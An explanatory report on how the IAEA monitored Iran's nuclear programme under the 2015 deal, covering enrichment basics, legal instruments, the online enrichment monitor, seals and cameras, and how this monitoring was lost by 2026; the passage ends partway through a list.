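# Continuous monitoring under the Iran nuclear deal and how it was lost

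## The 2015 Iran nuclear deal and how nuclear inspection works

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), or Iran nuclear deal, is an agreement that Iran reached in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and unusually close inspection, and the other parties lifted nuclear-related sanctions in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, or the Agency), the UN-linked body in Vienna that inspects nuclear programmes, checked Iran's compliance but was not a party to the deal.

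Nuclear inspectors work mostly through visits, during which they take measurements and compare them with the operator's records. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras. The 2015 deal kept these methods and added instruments that took continuous readings on the enrichment pipes, electronic seals, cameras in workshops that held no uranium, and monitoring of uranium ore from the mill onward. It also required outside approval of imports and banned weapons design work. Iran kept to the terms for about three years. From 2019, after the United States had left the deal, Iran cut back its commitments step by step, and by late 2026 inspectors had none of these additions left.

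### From ore to enriched uranium

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. About 99.3 percent is uranium-238, and about 0.7 percent is uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of U-235, and the resulting percentage is called the enrichment level. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while a weapon needs about 90 percent.

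A mill crushes uranium ore and leaches out the uranium, producing a powder called uranium ore concentrate, or yellowcake. A conversion plant turns the powder into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which becomes a gas when gently heated. An enrichment plant then feeds the gas into centrifuges. Inside each centrifuge, a thin-walled cylinder called the rotor tube spins fast enough to press the heavier molecules toward the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in U-235. Because one centrifuge achieves so little, operators pipe many together into a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas up to the next and its poorer gas back down.

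Every part of this chain can serve both fuel and weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that centrifuges can produce both low-enriched uranium for power reactors and highly enriched uranium for bombs. A country with a stock of reactor-grade material has already done most of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade material. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are U-235 and 993 are U-238. To reach 3.67 percent U-235, the level that the deal allowed, a plant has to remove about 809 of the U-238 atoms. Reaching 20 percent means removing another 156, reaching 60 percent only 23 more, and reaching 90 percent about 4 more. This count is idealised because real plants also lose some U-235 in the waste stream, but the proportions are roughly right.

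Two thresholds recur in the record of Iran's nuclear program. Uranium counts as highly enriched if it contains 20 percent or more U-235. The IAEA's measure of one bomb's worth of material, called a significant quantity, is 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium.

A country can also make a bomb from plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and must be chemically separated from the spent fuel. Under the deal, Iran agreed to rebuild its unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak to a safer design, send the spent fuel abroad and refrain from separation work for 15 years. The Congressional Research Service knows of no evidence that Iran has ever had a separation plant. The arguments over monitoring have mostly concerned uranium.

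### How inspectors keep track of material

The basic method is material accountancy, and it resembles an audit. The operator keeps books on all nuclear material and the state reports them to the IAEA. Inspectors then weigh, sample and measure enough of the material to test the books. For any plant and period, they work out:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

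The result should be zero, within measurement error, and someone has to explain any larger difference. In March 2022, for instance, inspectors verified the amount of uranium that Iran had dissolved at its conversion plant, and it did not match Iran's declaration. Iran supplied corrected accounts in February 2024, and the IAEA treated the matter as settled. Iran then withdrew the corrections in October 2024, which reopened the discrepancy.

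Accountancy depends on design information. For each facility, the state fills in a questionnaire on the layout, the equipment and how material moves through it. The IAEA examines the answers and then sends inspectors to compare them with the building. It has a continuing right to make these checks. If a plant has an outlet that inspectors do not know about, they will take no measurements there, and the accounts may balance even if material has left through it.

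Inspectors rely on containment and surveillance between visits. Containment means physical barriers, such as a vault or a closed vessel, and the seals that show whether anyone has opened them. Surveillance means cameras and other recording devices. A determined operator could still take something, but it would be hard to do so without leaving a trace.

Suppose an inspector weighs a steel cylinder of UF6, measures its enrichment level, puts a numbered seal on the valve and sets up a camera facing the storage bay. If the inspector returns three months later and finds the seal intact and no gaps in the footage, the old measurements don't need to be repeated. The IAEA then has continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that the item has not changed unobserved. If the seal is broken, or the camera was off for a week, continuity is lost. The inspector can still establish what the cylinder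 contains by weighing and measuring it again, provided it is still there and the inspector is allowed in.

A lost record is much harder to recover when it covered how much a workshop had produced. Inspectors cannot tell from the centrifuges they are shown how many others left the building while the cameras were off. The IAEA made this distinction in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a quarterly report to its governing board. It described its loss of continuity of knowledge over Iran's stocks of nuclear material as a matter to address urgently. It had lost continuity earlier for centrifuges, their parts, heavy water and ore concentrate, and did not expect to restore it.

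### The legal layers

Iran's duties to inspectors come from several instruments, which differ in how far they reach and in how easily Iran can drop them.

Inspections in Iran are based on its safeguards agreement. Iran ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, and the safeguards agreement that the treaty requires entered into force on 15 May 1974. It obliges Iran to declare all its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, to supply accounts and design information, and to let inspectors verify them. By June 2026 Iran had declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). As Davenport and Masterson point out in *Problems for IAEA Monitoring in Iran*, Iran remains bound by the agreement as a treaty member even if the 2015 deal collapses. In practice, the agreement gives inspectors little beyond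 what the state has declared. It does not cover uranium mining and milling, or workshops that build centrifuges but hold no nuclear material.

A technical rule attached to the safeguards agreement governs when Iran must reveal a new facility. The original version, Code 3.1, required design information normally no later than 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, so a state could build an entire enrichment plant in secret and declare it half a year before starting it up. Modified Code 3.1 requires the information as soon as the state decides to build. Iran accepted the modified rule in February 2003 and renounced it in March 2007. It later cited that renunciation to argue that it had done nothing wrong by not disclosing the Fordow enrichment plant until September 2009. The IAEA maintains that the safeguards agreement lets the two sides change such rules together but gives Iran no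 right to suspend them alone. Even so, the Agency's legal adviser said in March 2009 that it was difficult to call Iran's refusal to supply design information a breach in itself. Iran returned to the modified rule under the deal in January 2016 and dropped it again in February 2021.

The IAEA introduced the model Additional Protocol in 1997, after Iraq and North Korea had pursued covert weapons programmes while under ordinary safeguards. The protocol adds to those safeguards by giving inspectors information on the whole fuel cycle, including mines and component workshops, and short-notice access to places that the state has not declared as nuclear, where they can take environmental samples. Iran signed its protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until February 2006, but has never ratified it. The deal had Iran apply it provisionally and seek ratification later, but Iran stopped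 applying it in February 2021. In its June 2026 report, the IAEA described the lapse of modified Code 3.1 as contrary to the safeguards agreement itself. Because Iran had not ratified the Additional Protocol, the IAEA could object to that protocol's lapse only by citing resolutions of the UN Security Council and of its own board.

The deal also added its own measures, including the online instruments, daily access, and monitoring of rotors and ore. The parties described their undertakings as "voluntary measures" in the main text of the deal, which NTI, a US non-profit, has published. Security Council resolution 2231, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), endorsed the deal and asked the IAEA to verify Iran's commitments for their full duration. It also stated that the deal's provisions should set no precedent for any other country.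 Iran stated in the deal that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Britain, France and Germany later rejected Iran's use of that clause, while the US government held that the terms allowed it, as the Congressional Research Service records.

The deal also had no independent body to rule on compliance. The IAEA reported what it found but did not decide whether a party had violated the deal. The Joint Commission, made up of the deal's parties, oversaw its implementation and heard disputes, but left each government to judge compliance for itself. As a result, the measures that let inspectors see the most had the weakest legal basis.

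### What the deal limited, and where

*Annex I*, the deal's list of nuclear measures as published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), barred Iran for 15 years from enriching uranium above 3.67 percent and from keeping more than 300 kg of UF6 at that level, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. Iran had to sell any excess abroad or dilute it back to natural uranium. UF6 is about two-thirds uranium by weight, so 300 kg holds about 203 kg of uranium and about 7.4 kg of U-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. Even if Iran had broken its promises and enriched the whole permitted stock further, it would not have had enough for one bomb by the IAEA's measure.

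The deal also cut the number of enrichment centrifuges by about two-thirds. For ten years Iran could run at most 5,060 machines of its oldest type, the IR-1, in no more than 30 cascades. It moved the surplus into storage under IAEA monitoring and could use it only to replace failed machines. Iran could continue small-scale research on newer types, but had to mix the enriched and depleted gas back together so that no enriched uranium built up.

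Four sites matter most:

- Natanz is the main enrichment site, with a large underground plant and a smaller pilot plant for testing new centrifuges. For 15 years it was to be the only place in Iran where enrichment took place.
- Fordow is an enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. The deal turned it into a research centre, with no enrichment and no nuclear material for 15 years, though up to 1,044 IR-1 machines could stay in one wing.
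- Isfahan has the conversion plant that makes UF6, several fuel plants and a tunnel complex in which Iran has stored highly enriched uranium. On 12 June 2025 Iran also declared a new enrichment plant there. The IAEA planned a visit for the next day, when the Israeli attacks began, and in November 2026 it still had not seen the place, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).
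- Karaj, near Tehran, had a workshop that made centrifuge components. It was the deal, rather than the safeguards agreement, that put continuous IAEA surveillance there.

### How long each measure was to last

EEAS's annex gives each measure its own length, counted in most cases from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016.

| Measure | Agreed length | Due to end |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission approval of nuclear-related imports | 10 years | October 2025 |
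| Access to check that Iran used no enrichment method other than gas centrifuges | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Daily access, on request, to the Natanz and Fordow plants | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Continuous monitoring of centrifuges and equipment in storage | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Online enrichment monitors and electronic seals | 15 years or longer | January 2031 at the earliest |
| Surveillance of rotor tubes and bellows (flexible rotor joints), and of the machines that make them | 20 years | January 2036 |
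| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |
| Modified Code 3.1 | As long as the safeguards agreement is in force | No date |
| Additional Protocol | Provisional until ratification, then permanent | No date |
| Ban on weapons design work | Unlimited | No date |

The import line does not come from the annex, and summaries of the deal disagree on how long the measure was to last. Davenport and Masterson give ten years, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, lists the import channel among the 25-year measures. The text of resolution 2231 supports the ten-year figure, because the Security Council's review of imports is one of the resolution's provisions, all of which were to end ten years after the deal's Adoption Day, 18 October 2015.

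These dates were one of critics' main objections to the deal. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* summarizes their case: the other powers gave sanctions relief in exchange for temporary restrictions, and after ten years Iran could build up a large enrichment programme without breaking any promise. On this view, the deal would delay an Iranian bomb but not permanently prevent one. Defenders could point to the lower half of the table, which shows that inspectors would still be monitoring rotor production in 2035 and ore in 2040, and that the Additional Protocol would have no end date. In the IAEA Bulletin's *Iran and the IAEA* (2016), Tero Varjoranta, the Agency's head of safeguards, called the combined package a clear net gain for verification.

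Both descriptions are accurate, but they concern different dangers. A hidden enrichment plant needs uranium and centrifuges, and the 20-year and 25-year measures would have made it hard for Iran to obtain either without the IAEA noticing. Those measures would have done much less about a large, lawful plant at Natanz after 2031. With thousands of advanced centrifuges and no cap on enrichment level or stockpile size, Iran could have produced enough material for a bomb soon after deciding to, and cameras could have revealed this but not stopped it. The claim that the monitoring outlasted the limits is also only partly true. Daily access at Natanz was due to lapse on the same day as the 3.67 percent and 300 kg limits, and use of the online monitors was guaranteed for no longer than that.

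Iran exceeded the deal's enrichment limits in July 2019, in the deal's fourth year, and ended the extra monitoring in the sixth year, long before the expiry dates that the two sides had argued over.

### What the monitoring cost

The system was cheap for what it did. In 2016 the IAEA Bulletin put the additional cost at €9.2 million a year. The IAEA's budget for verification in Iran was then 2.3 times its level before an interim accord began in 2014, and its remote surveillance systems were sending almost twice as many images and readings a day. In September 2025 the IAEA estimated that applying the Additional Protocol and verifying the deal cost €10.4 million a year. Extrabudgetary contributions, which member states pledge voluntarily on top of their regular dues, provided €4.6 million of this, or about 44 percent. Iran had by then refused most of the work for more than four years, so the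 estimate probably reflects the cost of the full system rather than actual spending.

### Timeline, 2015 to 2026

- July 2015: Iran and the other parties agree the deal; the new monitoring starts in January 2016.
- May 2018: The United States leaves the deal, and a year later Iran begins to cut back its commitments.
- February 2021: Iran stops applying the Additional Protocol, modified Code 3.1 and the deal's extra monitoring.
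- June 2022: At Iran's request, the IAEA removes the cameras and instruments it had installed under the deal.
- June to September 2025: Israel and the United States bomb Iran's enrichment plants, inspectors leave, and European governments use the deal's "snapback" procedure to restore UN sanctions.
- 2026: The United States and Israel attack again from 28 February; in November the IAEA reports that its only inspections of the past quarter were at the Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

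## Measuring uranium enrichment continuously at Natanz

The IAEA used the online enrichment monitor (OLEM), a set of sensors attached to the outside of gas pipes at Natanz, to check the deal's 3.67 percent enrichment limit around the clock. Until then, inspectors had mostly relied on samples sent to a laboratory in Austria. The monitor could produce a reading every ten minutes with nobody present, but only for the gas in the stretch of pipe in front of it.

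### How the monitor works

A little over half of U-235 decays emit a gamma ray with an energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV). U-238 emits none at that energy. Some of the rays pass through the pipe wall and strike a sodium iodide crystal beside the pipe. Each ray that strikes the crystal produces a flash of light whose brightness depends on the ray's energy, so the electronics can count the flashes from rays near 186 keV.

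The count shows how much U-235 is in front of the detector. That alone does not give the enrichment level, because a doubled count could come from gas that is twice as enriched or from the same gas at twice the density. The monitor therefore works out the density as well, from a pressure sensor and from thermometers fixed to the outside of the pipe under insulation. March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues (2016), in *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe*, express the principle as a proportion:

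E(t) ∝ R(t) / ρ(P, T)

A calibration constant turns the proportion into an equation, E = K × R / ρ. At the low pressures in these pipes, the ideal gas law is a good enough guide to density:

ρ = P × M / (Rg × T)

The symbols are:

- E(t) is the enrichment level at time t, in percent U-235.
- R(t) is the count rate from the gas, in counts per second, after subtracting the background.
- ρ is the density of the UF6 gas, in kilograms per cubic metre.
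- P is the gas pressure, in pascals.
- T is the gas temperature, in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273).
- M is the mass of one mole of UF6, 0.352 kg.
- Rg is the universal gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin.
- K is the calibration constant, which depends on the detector, the pipe and the range of energies counted.

In one measurement by March-Leuba and colleagues, the gas contained 4.62 percent U-235 at a pressure of 41.2 torr (5,493 pascals), about a twentieth of atmospheric pressure, and the detector recorded 7.727 counts per second above background. If the gas was at 23°C (296 K), its density was 5,493 × 0.352 / (8.314 × 296), or 0.786 kg per cubic metre. With the published constant of 0.467, the calculated enrichment is 0.467 × 7.727 / 0.786, or about 4.6 percent.

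If the pressure sensor reads 10 percent too high, the calculated density rises by 10 percent and the calculated enrichment falls to about 4.18 percent. If the sensor reads 10 percent too low, the calculated enrichment rises to 5.11 percent. A reading 10 percent too high could hide a modest breach of the deal, because gas at 4.0 percent would register as 3.64 percent, just under the limit. Temperature matters less, because the formula uses the absolute scale and an error of 3 degrees changes the result by only 1 percent. An operator who wanted to falsify the result would therefore have reason to interfere with the pressure reading. March-Leuba and colleagues describe two ways to obtain that reading, either from an IAEA sensor or from a device that reads one of the operator's own gauges.

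Random variation in the counts limits how quickly the instrument can measure enrichment. At 7.7 counts per second, ten minutes yields about 4,600 counts, with a random variation of roughly the square root of that number, 68, or 1.5 percent. The background adds some noise too. Averaging over a longer period reduces both but slows the response.

### The earlier monitor and laboratory samples

The IAEA already had an instrument that monitored enrichment continuously, the Continuous Enrichment Monitor (CEMO), but it was a simpler yes/no alarm that either confirmed that a pipe carried low-enriched uranium or failed to confirm it. British developers built it for the IAEA, and Urenco, a European enrichment company, let them test it on eight cascades at its plant in Capenhurst, England, from July 1992. *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants*, by Baker, Dekker and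 colleagues at Urenco, describes the trial.

CEMO also counted the 186 keV gamma rays, but it used X-rays instead of a pressure gauge to measure the amount of gas. A small source of radioactive cadmium-109 sent weak X-rays across the pipe, and the denser the gas, the fewer of them reached the other side. Cadmium-109 loses half its strength in about 15 months, so the source needs replacing. CEMO also had to work with very little gas because it sat on pipes close to the cascades, where the pressure was between one hundred and several hundred pascals, or roughly one to a few torr.

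The newer monitor sits further along, after a pump has raised the pressure to around 40 torr. The gas there is many times denser, so it gives a much stronger signal. Operators also have fewer trade secrets to protect there, as March-Leuba and colleagues note, so inspectors can measure the pressure directly. With a better signal and no radioactive source, the instrument can provide an actual enrichment level. The disadvantage is that the pipe carries the combined output of several cascades. At Capenhurst, each of the eight cascades had its own CEMO detector, which could show when that cascade went off line and for how long.

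Laboratory analysis remains more precise than either monitor, but according to the IAEA it can take three weeks or longer, mainly because of the time needed to ship samples from Iran to Austria. A sample also shows the enrichment level only at the moment it was taken, and an operator might change the level after the inspector leaves. Baker and colleagues report that a Urenco cascade takes hours to settle at a new enrichment level, so readings every ten minutes would detect such a change while it was under way. The IAEA planned to use continuous monitoring and laboratory analysis together, taking fewer samples than before.

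### The Oak Ridge tests

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Tennessee, led the monitor's development with Los Alamos National Laboratory. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *OLEM* (2016) traces the design to earlier monitoring of a US-Russian agreement to dilute highly enriched uranium for use as fuel.

March-Leuba and colleagues tested the instrument at Oak Ridge from 4 to 15 August 2014 on a flow loop, a closed circuit of metal pipe in which a pump keeps UF6 moving. They mounted the detector on a section of 1.5-inch stainless steel pipe that they had fitted to the loop. For each run, they pumped the loop down to a near vacuum and let in UF6 of known enrichment. They used an infrared instrument to check that the gas was UF6, because other gases would have raised the pressure without adding uranium. Once the gas was circulating, they changed the pressure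 in steps. The monitor saved a spectrum (a count of gamma rays sorted by energy) every ten minutes, and the team averaged the spectra taken at each pressure.

They tried several ways of turning a spectrum into a count. The "peak" method below counts only what rises above a line drawn under the 186 keV peak. The "window" method counts everything between 165 and 220 keV, then subtracts the background. The values in the last two columns of the table were calculated by applying the published constants to the published counts at the highest pressure in each row, assuming a gas temperature of 23°C.

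| U-235 in the gas (%) | Pressures tested (torr) | Peak method (%) | Window method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 9.5, 21.3, 35.4, 48.5 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 2.97 | 7.0, 25.2, 42.5 | 3.12 | 2.92 |
| 4.62 | 15.1, 18.0, 25.4, 30.9, 35.6, 41.2, 45.6 | 4.62 | 4.70 |
| 6.00 | 9.3, 29.0, 57.0 | 6.06 | 5.62 |
| 93.7 | 6.3, 11.2, 14.9 | about 100 | about 94 |

The row for 4.62 percent is not an independent check, because March-Leuba and colleagues used that gas to set the constants. They estimated the uncertainty at 1.3 to 2.6 percent for the constants, depending on the method, and about 1 torr for the pressure. They also ran the software on 100 hours of simulated data for gas enriched to 5 percent, with a shifting background, and the average result was within 1 percent of the true value.

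The measurements on real gas scatter more widely than that, with errors of up to 7 percent in the table. March-Leuba and colleagues treat the 93.7 percent gas as an outlier, partly because they measured it only at low pressure, where a small pressure error matters more. An error of 1 torr is 16 percent of the reading at 6.3 torr, but 2.4 percent at 41.2 torr. Pressure error cannot explain the whole discrepancy, however, because it would have changed the results of both methods in the same proportion. The methods used the same pressure readings, yet their results differ by about 6 percent, so part of the error must come from the way the software extracts the count. March-Leuba and colleagues also excluded data they judged unreliable after mishaps during the runs, so the published figures describe the instrument when it was working well.

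This was accurate enough to detect a clear breach of the deal. At the limit of 3.67 percent enrichment, a 5 percent error is 0.18 percentage points, so a single reading could not reliably distinguish 3.67 from 3.8 percent but could easily distinguish 3.67 from 4.5 percent. Highly enriched uranium would give a reading at least five times the limit.

A monitor that stays on one pipe for months can be more accurate, because its calibration errors stay fixed and inspectors can correct them against laboratory samples. Los Alamos tested a related instrument, the Advanced Enrichment Monitor, at Capenhurst. *From the Lab to the Real World* (Lombardi, 2012) reports an error well below 1 percent over about two months there. *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP* (2012) reports accuracy normally better than 1 percent, though some readings jumped by about 2 percent, possibly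 because of clock errors.

Pressure also matters in working plants. *Development of an On-line Uranium Enrichment Monitor* (2014) describes a separate instrument with the same kind of detector and reports scatter below 1 percent only for counts of two minutes or more and pressures above 2,000 pascals, or 15 torr. None of these results automatically applies to a different pipe, because a thicker wall absorbs more of the gamma rays and the Oak Ridge constants are valid for only one size of steel pipe.

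### Uranium deposits on the pipe wall

UF6 reacts with traces of moisture and with surfaces, and gradually leaves solid uranium on the inside of the pipe. The U-235 in these deposits emits the same 186 keV gamma rays as the U-235 in the gas, so the detector cannot tell them apart. If the software counted the deposits as gas, it would report too high an enrichment level. In *Modeling and Analysis Methods for an On-Line Enrichment Monitor*, Smith, Jarman and colleagues call separating the gas signal from this background the key challenge of the measurement. They wrote a program that generates artificial readings to study conditions that would be hard to create in a real plant.

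The deposits can produce a stronger signal than the gas. At Capenhurst, one CEMO detector was installed before its cascade received any UF6. Later interruptions in the gas supply showed that the deposit signal was more than twice as strong as the gas signal, and the developers had to change the calibration.

The newer monitor uses changes in pressure to separate the gas signal from the background. When the pressure rises, the gas contributes more counts, while the deposits and the room contribute the same number. In the Oak Ridge tests, the background setting for the window method was 11.8 counts per second, almost as much as the 4.62 percent gas produced at 41.2 torr. With that background included, the total was 16.2 counts per second at 15.1 torr and 25.7 at 45.6 torr. A straight line through those two points gives about 11.5 counts per second at zero pressure, where there is no gas and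 all the counts are background. The slope of the line gives the enrichment level.

The method also corrects for a constant offset in the pressure sensor. If the sensor always reads 1 torr too high, the whole line shifts sideways without changing its slope, so the enrichment result is still correct. But a sensor that reads 10 percent too high at every pressure changes the slope, so the error in the earlier example remains.

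A more serious weakness is that the method needs the pressure to vary. It often does, for instance when workers attach or remove the cylinders that collect the product, but in a steadily running pipe it may vary too little for the software to calculate the background. For such pipes, March-Leuba and colleagues propose taking one reading, assuming that the operator's declared enrichment level is correct, and calculating the background from that. If the declaration were false at that moment, the error would become part of the calibration, and later readings would appear to confirm the false level. Inspectors can prevent this by taking a sample for laboratory analysis at the same time, so the continuous monitor still depends on the slower method for its initial calibration.

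Later designs measure the gas and the deposits separately. *Multi-detector system approach for unattended uranium enrichment monitoring* (2018) describes a Los Alamos prototype with two detectors, one placed to receive mostly gas signal and the other mostly deposit signal. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, has pursued a similar idea with collimators, shields with an opening that restrict what a detector is exposed to. A wide opening and a narrow one take in different proportions of pipe wall and gas. If C1 and C2 are the two count rates, G the amount of U-235 in the gas and D the amount in the deposits, then:

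C1 = a1 × G + b1 × D

C2 = a2 × G + b2 × D

Calibration supplies the four constants a1, a2, b1 and b2. Two equations are enough to find two unknowns, and eliminating D gives:

G = (b2 × C1 − b1 × C2) / (a1 × b2 − a2 × b1)

The software can now subtract the deposits' signal without a change in pressure, although the monitor still needs a pressure reading to calculate the gas density. *Advancing The On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) Capability* (Ely, Guerrero and colleagues, 2021) modelled this approach with small cadmium zinc telluride detectors. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has since built a prototype about half the size and weight of the existing monitor. Its article *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (January 2026) announced several months of testing at an IAEA centre in the United Kingdom, long enough for deposits to build up in the pipes. This work came too late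 for Natanz, where analysts had to estimate the deposits' signal from the data and subtract it afterwards.

### Installation at Natanz

The IAEA had already been planning such a monitor for enrichment plants in general, and sped up the work once the deal required one. James Ely, a physicist on leave from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, led the Agency team that turned the Oak Ridge prototype into a small production run. The IAEA installed the equipment at Natanz's main underground plant in January 2016, as part of the preparations for Implementation Day. This was the first time the Agency had deployed the monitor.

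Because the equipment would spend most of its time in the hands of the country under inspection, the IAEA put the components in sealed boxes, ran the connections between them through special tubing, and used a paint that would show attempts at tampering. The detectors fed a computer in a sealed cabinet on the site, which calculated the results, stored them and sent out encrypted data. Batteries could keep the system running through a power cut. Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues (2016), in *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*, write that the monitor was designed to go outside the cascade halls, where technicians could reach it more easily.

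The monitors' clearest public success came in July 2019, when Iran crossed the 3.67 percent limit. On 7 July Iran gave the IAEA new design information for enrichment up to 5 percent. The next day Iran said it was enriching to about 4.5 percent, and the IAEA used the monitors to verify that enrichment was above the limit. Inspectors took samples the same day, but the IAEA could report to its board without waiting for the laboratory results. The episode shows that the monitors could confirm a breach quickly, but because Iran had announced the change, it is weaker evidence of how they would have performed against an operator trying to hide one.

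The monitor kept recording after Iran began withholding its data in February 2021, until the IAEA removed it in June 2022.

### What the monitor could not detect

The monitor measured gas in a pipe the IAEA knew about, so an operator could evade it by sending gas elsewhere. Suppose ten cascades feed one pipe and the operator disconnects one. The other nine still produce gas at 3.5 percent, so the enrichment reading does not change. The flow falls by a tenth, which might have an innocent explanation. The disconnected cascade could then be fed enriched uranium and enrich it further. The Oak Ridge paper *A Robust and Flexible Design for GCEP Unattended Online Enrichment Monitoring* acknowledges that the monitor could give early warning that a plant was making highly enriched uranium, but would not directly detect one cascade isolated to make it.

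Baker and colleagues had raised a related problem with CEMO. If someone can draw off gas between the cascades and the monitor, inspectors need seals or cameras at that point to get the full benefit of the instrument. More monitors would help, but *A Robust Infrastructure Design for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant* estimates that a modern plant with eight production units could need up to 24 detectors, one on each pipe carrying feed, product or depleted gas. Even then, inspectors would have to walk through the halls with the design information to find an unexpected pipe.

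The monitor also measured only the enrichment level, not the quantity of uranium. A month of readings at 3.5 percent is consistent with 50 kg of product or 500 kg, so inspectors could not enforce the deal's 300 kg limit with the monitor alone. They had to weigh the cylinders or measure the flow. Lebrun and colleagues explain that combining these measurements with the enrichment readings could give a nearly continuous account of the U-235 entering and leaving a plant.

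For the same reason, the monitor could not count centrifuges. Adding cascades of the same kind increases the output but can leave its enrichment level unchanged. Centrifuges in storage or in a workshop do not affect the reading, so the IAEA needed separate surveillance for them. An instrument at Natanz also could not detect an undeclared enrichment plant elsewhere.

### Why Fordow had no monitor

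The IAEA did not install an enrichment monitor at Fordow because the deal barred enrichment there (Davenport, *IAEA Begins to Reinstall Cameras in Iran*, 2023). Inspectors could check compliance by visiting the plant and confirming that it held no uranium.

The arrangement made sense only while Iran observed the ban. Iran began feeding UF6 into centrifuges at Fordow in November 2019, and in January 2021 it began enriching uranium there up to 20 percent. That April it began producing 60 percent material at the smaller pilot plant at Natanz. The main Natanz plant, which had the monitor, continued to enrich only up to 5 percent, according to the IAEA. Fordow and the pilot plant had no such monitor, so the Agency had to rely on visits and samples to check the most sensitive enrichment in Iran.

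The IAEA tried to fill this gap in 2023, after finding uranium particles enriched to 83.7 percent at Fordow. The IAEA (2023) told its board in June that it had installed an enrichment monitoring device at Fordow and another at the Natanz pilot plant in late April and early May, the first at either site. The Institute for Science and International Security (2023), a Washington research group, notes that these devices came under Iran's safeguards agreement rather than the 2015 deal. By September, early data showed that the devices generally worked, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). The IAEA had not yet put them into regular service because that required technical adjustments and changes to operating procedures that it was still discussing with Iran.

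## Seals, cameras and daily access at the enrichment plants

At Natanz and Fordow, the IAEA relied on seals, cameras and visits for everything the enrichment monitor could not measure. Camera images could show who had opened a seal, and an inspector could then go to the place and compare it with the record.

### Seals and cameras

The IAEA's most common seal is a numbered, single-use metal cap. The Agency records the unique markings on the cap's inner surface before issuing it. At the next visit, the inspector replaces the cap and takes the old one back to headquarters, where staff compare its markings with the record. The comparison can reveal tampering, but not exactly when it happened.

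An electronic seal consists of a loop of optical fibre and a unit that sends a pulse of light around it at short intervals. If someone opens the loop, the pulse does not return, and the unit stores the date, time and duration of the opening in an encrypted memory. The IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* explains that plant operators may attach and detach these seals themselves, because inspectors can later compare each opening with the work the operator declared. If the seal recorded an opening at two in the morning and the operator had declared nothing, inspectors would check the camera images from that hour.

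The cameras take still pictures, which use less battery power than video and are easier to analyse. The interval between pictures ranges from one second to ten minutes or more. Enrichment plants need short intervals, but storage areas can have longer ones because moving heavy items with a crane takes long enough to show up in infrequent pictures. Software picks out the images in which something moved, and inspectors check whether the movement fits the plant's normal and reported work.

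The IAEA encrypts the images so that outsiders cannot read them, and authenticates them so that inspectors can confirm which camera took each image and that nobody has altered it since. The camera's housing protects the secret keys and shows signs of any attempt to open it. These measures cannot stop someone from covering the lens. The blank images would still pass authentication, but inspectors would know that they had a gap to explain.

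### Where the recordings went

In 2021, more than 400 of the IAEA's 1,250 cameras worldwide sent their data directly to Vienna, according to IranWire. The Iran deal was more restrictive. Section N of its nuclear annex, in the text published by the UN Security Council (2016), let the IAEA use electronic seals that "communicate their status within nuclear sites" to inspectors. It also required Iran to help the Agency collect readings automatically from installed instruments and send them to an IAEA working space at each site. *Inspections and Monitoring*, a guide to the deal written before it took effect, says this meant the Agency could not send the data directly to its headquarters.

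In 2016 the IAEA Bulletin described remote surveillance systems "transmitting" images to the IAEA, without specifying where the images arrived. The wording of the annex suggests they more likely went to the room at the site. Iran's position had not softened by 2023, when Behrouz Kamalvandi, spokesman for its atomic energy organisation, rejected any online inspection of its nuclear facilities, the Financial Tribune reported.

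Automatic collection was still an advance. Under the 2013 interim accord, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *Appendix C*, inspectors visited Natanz and Fordow daily to access "offline surveillance records". From 2016, the readings were collected in one room on the site. The record was close to continuous, but inspectors learned of an event only when they next visited the room, and Iran could withhold the data by denying them access.

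### A stored centrifuge

Natanz had more than 16,000 centrifuges before the deal, and Iran could keep only 5,060 of them in place. The deal let Iran store the rest rather than destroy them, and it moved them to Hall B, a second hall in the underground plant, along with surplus pipework, valves and the frequency inverters that power the machines. Iran Watch puts the stock at about 10,000 IR-1 machines and 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2m. Surplus machines from Fordow and the Natanz pilot plant went to the same hall. Iran physically disabled equipment in only a few places. In one pilot-plant cascade, for example, it removed the rotors and filled the pipes with epoxy resin.

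An IR-1 that Iran removed in late 2015 would have gone through the following steps:

1. Iran disconnected the machine and moved it to Hall B under IAEA verification.
2. The IAEA monitored the hall continuously, using seals and cameras as necessary, to confirm that the machine stayed there (paragraph 70 of the annex).
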